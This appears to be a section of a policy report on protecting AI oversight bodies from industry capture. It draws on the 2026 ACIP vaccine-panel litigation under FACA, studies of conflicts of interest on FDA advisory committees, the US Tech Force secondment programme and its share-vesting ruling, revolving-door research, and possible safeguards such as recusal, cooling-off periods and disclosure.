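HHS also changed the childhood vaccine schedule without involving ACIP. On 5 January 2026 Jim O'Neill, the acting CDC director, cut the number of routinely recommended vaccines from 17 to 11. President Trump had asked HHS to bring the schedule into line with those of other developed countries, and O'Neill cited discussions with health officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark.

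### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The main legal protection for ACIP is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which covers most groups that include outsiders and advise federal agencies. An agency must give the committee a charter, announce its meetings, generally open them to the public, and make its minutes and papers available. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the committee's work. The agency must also prevent inappropriate influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members, so the act addresses both industry and political capture.

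FACA's balance rule doesn't specify which views count or how many seats each should have, and courts disagree about whether they can enforce it. In 2008 the federal appeals court in San Francisco refused to decide whether trade advisory committees needed public health members, because it found no workable standard in the act.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued HHS in July 2025 over an earlier change to COVID-19 vaccine advice, and later challenged ACIP's new membership under FACA. Murphy, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts, ruled on 16 March 2026 that the plaintiffs would probably succeed. Kennedy had replaced the members without the rigorous screening that HHS had used for decades. The judge reviewed each appointee's qualifications and suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, according to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026). He also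 suspended the new committee's votes and O'Neill's schedule.

HHS argued that courts could not review the schedule because it was only a set of recommendations. Murphy applied the same test of final agency action that had kept the EPA's coal-mining guidance from being reviewed, but found the schedule reviewable because it affects insurance coverage and legal liability. The government's lawyer also argued that no court could review even a CDC recommendation to catch measles. Murphy disagreed because a judge could compare such advice with the statutory goal of preventing disease.

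Murphy held that O'Neill could not change the schedule without ACIP because several statutes name the committee, and those references would mean nothing if the CDC could ignore it. An AI law could similarly protect a panel by requiring officials to consider its advice before they change a threshold, though this would not stop them from replacing the panel's members.

FACA protects the task force less than ACIP because Congress expressly exempted the task force from the act, even though its grades need no adoption by the CDC director. In the ACIP case, the medical groups had to explain why *Braidwood* had not also removed ACIP from FACA's protection. They argued that ACIP was still primarily advisory because its recommendations bind insurers only after the CDC director adopts them.

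Murphy's order also stopped the committee's work. BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy’s changes to ACIP vaccine schedules* reports that he noted ACIP could not meet without nearly all its members. HHS therefore had to cancel the meeting planned for 18 and 19 March. A new vaccine would have no ACIP recommendation, so the act would not require insurers to pay for it.

Each side blamed the other for the delay. The government's *Defendants Notice of Appeal* (2026) is dated 29 April, more than six weeks after the order, and the government didn't ask for a faster appeal until June. The medical groups called its arguments for urgency a "red herring" and said HHS had stalled for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

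The appeals court heard arguments in Boston on 6 October. Justice Department lawyer Matthew Zorn said ACIP was not meeting because of concern that the courts might also block new appointments, according to Raymond (2026), *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. He asked the judges to lift the order so that Kennedy could rebuild the committee. The judges seemed to doubt Murphy's reasoning, and one said he could not tell what authority the order relied on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. If the appeals court reverses the order on that ground, FACA's balance rule will be harder to enforce, at least in New England. The appointments remained suspended after the hearing, pending a decision.

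### How advisers with financial ties vote

Kennedy's criticism of ACIP assumes that advisers with company money vote differently from those without it. The best evidence on this comes from the committees that advise the FDA on new drugs, because their members disclose interests and vote on specific products. The FDA does not have to follow these votes, but a 2019 study in the *Milbank Quarterly* found that the agency departed from only 22 per cent of them between 2008 and 2015.

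Kanter, then publishing as Genevieve Pham-Kanter, examined these votes in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). Her data covered 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared how often members with different financial interests voted for the sponsor, the company seeking approval.

The last column of the table converts her odds ratios into probabilities, assuming a member without ties would be equally likely to vote either way.

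| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with no ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times (no clear difference) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times | 60% |
| Sponsor only, as a member of its advisory board | 4.97 times | 83% |

Pham-Kanter found the voting pattern that would point to capture, but only among members with ties exclusively to the sponsor. If three members of an evenly divided panel of 12 joined the sponsor's advisory board, the expected number of favourable votes would rise from six to seven, enough to break the tie.

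The study does not prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already favor its drug. The estimate for advisory boards is also imprecise, since its p-value of 0.005 is compatible with a true ratio from about 1.6 to 15.

An earlier study by Peter Lurie and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2006, examined FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. It found that excluding members with conflicts of interest would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting. Bias of this size matters most in close votes.

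Disclosure of current interests before a vote also misses payments that members receive afterwards. In 2018, the journal *Science* investigated 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drugs it then approved. About 40 of them later received more than $10,000 from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. The investigation had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the prospect of payment had influenced their votes.

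Excluding everyone with a company tie can also make a panel hard to staff. Congress restricted waivers for FDA advisers with conflicts in 2007 and relaxed the restrictions in 2012, partly because the agency had trouble filling seats. An AI panel would have even fewer unconnected experts to choose from. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that the panel should be strictest with people who have ties to a single developer. When it evaluates one company's model, it could more safely accept a researcher with grants from several developers. Competing ties would offer less protection when the panel sets a rule for the whole industry, because all the companies may want a weak rule.

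## Staff on loan from industry

An advisory panel can bring in a professor for one day to vote, but an office that tests AI models needs full-time specialists and rarely matches company pay. It can get some of them through secondment, a temporary posting for someone who keeps a tie to an outside employer or expects to return to one.

Most federal civil servants are paid on the General Schedule, which has a maximum of $197,200 in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, more than seven times that maximum before counting salaries. A few very large awards probably raise the average, and the gap is smaller for people starting their careers.

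### Ways into government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some non-profits. Congress wanted different levels of government to share expertise, and the act doesn't cover companies. A computer science professor can spend two years at an AI testing office under the act, but an engineer from an AI developer would have to join under a different arrangement. Excluding companies doesn't guarantee independence, though, since the professor may also consult for the developer.

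| Route | Who pays | How long | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Agency and home employer agree a split | Up to two years, extendable to four | Main federal conflict laws apply |
| Special government employee | Agency, outside employer or both | Up to 130 days in any 365 | Recusal applies, but outside pay is allowed and some waivers are easier |
| Guest researcher | Usually the home institution | As agreed | Mostly the terms of the agreement, since the researcher is generally not a federal employee |
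| Fellowship | Agency or a foundation | Often one or two years | Federal conflict laws apply if the fellow becomes a federal employee |
| Unpaid leave from a company | Agency, while company shares may keep vesting | One to two years in the Tech Force | Federal conflict laws apply in full |

The main conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for federal employees to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect their own finances. According to the Office of Government Ethics, an outside employer's interests count as the employee's own even if the outside position is unpaid. An engineer on unpaid leave from a developer must therefore recuse themselves from matters that affect the developer.

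A contract or an investigation is a particular matter, and so is a rule aimed at one small industry. A guideline on testing the most advanced models looks narrow enough to qualify. But recusal also requires a direct and predictable effect on the company, and a lawyer could argue that a voluntary guideline has no such effect. The argument for recusal would then be weakest for officially voluntary documents, even if firms follow them in practice.

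An agency can waive the rule if it judges the interest too small to affect the person's integrity. In 2025 the White House gave such waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, so that he could work on both subjects despite his remaining investments. An agency can also grant a waiver to a special government employee on an advisory committee if its need for the person's expertise outweighs the potential conflict of interest. These committee members need no waiver to discuss a general rule that affects their employer in the same way as its competitors, unless they own shares in their employer.

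People who resign from a company face lighter rules than people on leave. For a year they should normally stay out of matters in which their former employer is a party, such as a contract or a lawsuit. If the company gave them a special severance payment of more than $10,000, the period can be two years, though the agency may waive or shorten it, according to *How to Be Impartial in Performing Official Duties*. A general guideline has no parties, so an engineer who left a developer last month and sold all their shares in it could help write one.

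### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force is the largest current programme for bringing technologists into government temporarily. The Office of Personnel Management launched it in December 2025 and aimed to place 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, in agencies for two years. The same administration had pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

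About 20 companies joined Tech Force at the start, and OPM later counted more than 40, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI and Palantir. According to OPM, partners offer training and mentoring, nominate employees for temporary service and help create routes into the private sector for people finishing the programme. The agencies choose and pay the recruits. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000.

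OPM had aimed for 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026, but only ten people had started work by May and about 60 by June. In November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put the number at about 500, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials blamed the delays on long onboarding procedures and, in one case, the legal preference for veterans. Even so, 500 is twice as many as the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired in its first year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

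Most of the recruits are not on leave from a company. The engineering managers do keep a job to return to, and OPM wanted more than 100 of them from its partners. The first had started at OPM itself by June, and FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* described the expected number as small.

In March 2026, the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, issued rules for appointing staff nominated by companies. Nominees apply through job announcements that do not appear in public searches and can be opened only with a link. The department's ethics lawyers screen them for conflicts of interest, and nominees may not work on matters that would affect their employer's finances. Appointments last up to two years and can be extended to four (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program*, 2026).

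### Keeping the shares

Technology companies pay many employees partly in restricted stock units, which turn into shares on fixed dates if the employee stays. Another criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 209, forbids outsiders from paying federal employees for their government work. If the shares counted as such pay, managers would have to give them up or restructure them. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, called this an "existential challenge" for the programme.

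The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, removed the obstacle in March 2026. Its opinion, *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), holds that shares granted for earlier work may generally keep vesting during government service. The test is whether the payment has an intentional, direct link to the government job. That link is probably absent if the company granted the shares before it nominated the employee and treats other kinds of leave similarly.

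Suppose a company granted a manager shares worth $600,000 in December 2024, vesting in 12 equal quarterly instalments over three years. During one year in government, four instalments would vest, worth $200,000 at the original price. That is slightly more than the highest General Schedule salary, so a manager paid that salary would receive about half of that year's income from the company while working for the public.

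OPM asked the lawyers to assume that participants would recuse from anything affecting their company, so the opinion doesn't test whether recusal works. The lawyers also understood that participants would work on separate technology projects and not make policy. They did not cover executives' pay packages or the particular problems of start-ups, and they advised that companies nominate people only after making any discretionary share grants. But they say in a footnote that their reasoning could apply to similar arrangements elsewhere, and Kupor promised more exchange programmes. A scheme that placed developers' staff in an office writing AI guidelines would raise a harder question, because those staff could influence rules for their employers.

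Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government was replacing its own staff with people who might still be beholden to a company. According to Fortune (2026), Kupor said OPM would not put former company staff in a position to make purchasing decisions. OPM says the share ruling helps it recruit people who would otherwise never serve.

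CREW also asked OPM's inspector general in August to investigate Kupor, who had promoted the programme while owning shares in one of its partners, the trading company Robinhood. In June he had reported selling Robinhood shares worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million, according to CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*. This is a complaint, not a finding that Kupor broke the law.

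The early-career recruits, who are the larger group, have no company to return to, but the programme encourages them to look for one. Hennecken, who runs the programme for OPM, writes in *Generating Alpha at OPM* that partners value "being able to recruit these individuals after their terms in government", and presents help with moving to a company as part of the programme's appeal to young engineers. As a result, some of them will judge a supplier's product while hoping for a job with that supplier.

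### Whether moving between jobs changes decisions

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on how industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine control of information. Staff moving between companies and government was not among the six channels they named most often. The interviews are evidence of what experts worry about, but not of how often any of it changes a decision.

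Patents provide better evidence, because examiners make thousands of similar decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers. The patents were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring, which makes it harder to argue that examiners simply joined companies whose work they admired.

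In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. By contrast, enforcement here was on the whole tougher when the lawyers later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC. Law firms want people who know how to fight these cases, and lawyers can best prove they do by winning them.

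Research on bank regulation offers some support for this. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more people moved in both directions between banking regulators and private employers when enforcement was intense. That would be unlikely if banks were rewarding officials for going easy on them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi think banks hire officials because they understand complicated rules, which could tempt regulators to make the rules more complicated than necessary.

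Patent examiners and trial lawyers probably behave differently because their future employers see and want different things. An examiner's favour goes to a company that may later hire the examiner, and few outsiders notice it. A trial lawyer shows skill in public, and the future employer is not the defendant. In AI, a tester who gets public credit for finding a dangerous flaw has reason to be strict, because any developer's security team would want to hire that person. An official who privately agrees to let a company report less often is closer to the patent examiner. The federal testing centre's results on American models are confidential, so its staff have fewer chances to earn a reputation for strictness than their British counterparts, whom companies credit publicly.

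So few people advise on AI policy that such moves are common. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53 lists 18 writers and advisers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, Dean Ball to OpenAI and Michael Chen to a California agency, and two co-authors now work for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

Those moves don't by themselves prove bias. Developers and state agencies both hire policy experts for their knowledge of the law, so the same expertise explains both the advice and the later job. Cuéllar finished work on the report before joining Anthropic. Showing bias would require evidence that the people who moved had argued for weaker rules than colleagues who stayed, or had changed their position once job talks began. Officials can also be too suspicious of industry ties, as when they ousted the testing centre's new head in April 2026, apparently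 in part over a previous job at Anthropic.

### How well the safeguards would work

Recusal works best when an official's duties concern many companies and only one poses a conflict. A manager on leave from Microsoft can help the Treasury modernize its payment systems and leave Microsoft's contracts to someone else. Recusal is much harder in an office that writes guidelines for the few largest developers. If three of its ten specialists came from those developers and the conflict law applied, all three might have to recuse themselves from every major guideline, and the office would lose the expertise it had borrowed them for.

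Federal employees must also recuse themselves from matters affecting a company while they seek work there, and postponing job talks does not lift the restriction. But most need not file a notice, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *Seeking Employment and Post-Government Restrictions* (2024), so their supervisors may not know. The rule does not cover employees who merely hope for an offer, though the patent study suggests that hope can be enough to influence their decisions.

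**Cooling-off periods** limit what people do after leaving government. Former federal employees may never represent others before the government in a specific case, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year. This one-year ban does not cover Tech Force fellows at grade GS-14, because their pay is below its threshold. Congress was stricter with an earlier exchange of technology staff, begun in 2002. It applied the one-year ban to company employees regardless of pay and barred them from helping anyone with the agency's contracts for the same period.

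Officials seem to care about such limits. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found federal salaries clustered just below the level at which the one-year ban begins, as if some employees gave up pay to avoid it. Extending the 2002 rule to Tech Force managers would place little burden on them, since they could still return to their old jobs. Banning that return would end the scheme, because few managers would take a two-year post if it meant giving up their career.

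**A cap on seconded staff** would do more if it limited how many of them may draft or approve a text, rather than their total number. The planned 100 managers among 1,000 recruits would be 10 per cent, but if each led a team of nine, every team would have a leader from industry. The Defense Department's exchange programme already works partly in this way. Company staff may not supervise the department's employees or do work reserved for government officials unless the secretary asks, and they may not see nonpublic information of business value, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021).

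**Published interests** let outsiders check the other safeguards. CREW could complain about Kupor's shares because senior officials must report their trades publicly. GS-14 fellows generally file no public report, and the Commerce Department decides post by post whether they must file at all. An agency could publish each seconded person's employer, the date the leave ends and the subjects the person must avoid, without revealing the value of anyone's shares. Researchers could then compare the decisions of people with and without ties, as they did for the FDA's drug advisers, though disclosure would not stop a biased decision.

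**Public pay**, if high enough, would remove the need for company shares. Paying 50 specialists $200,000 more each would cost $10 million a year, as much as the federal testing centre's regular budget. A levy on developers could raise that sum; New York funds its office with a levy. Split equally among five companies, that would be $2 million each, little more than OpenAI's average stock award for one employee. The companies would fund the office, but none could choose whose salary it paid. Congress would still have to lift the salary limit.

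Higher pay would not stop people from wanting to work for a developer later. A bill introduced in the House in November 2026 would instead give federal technology fellows a faster path to permanent government jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Fellows who could stay in government would have less reason to please the companies that might hire them next.
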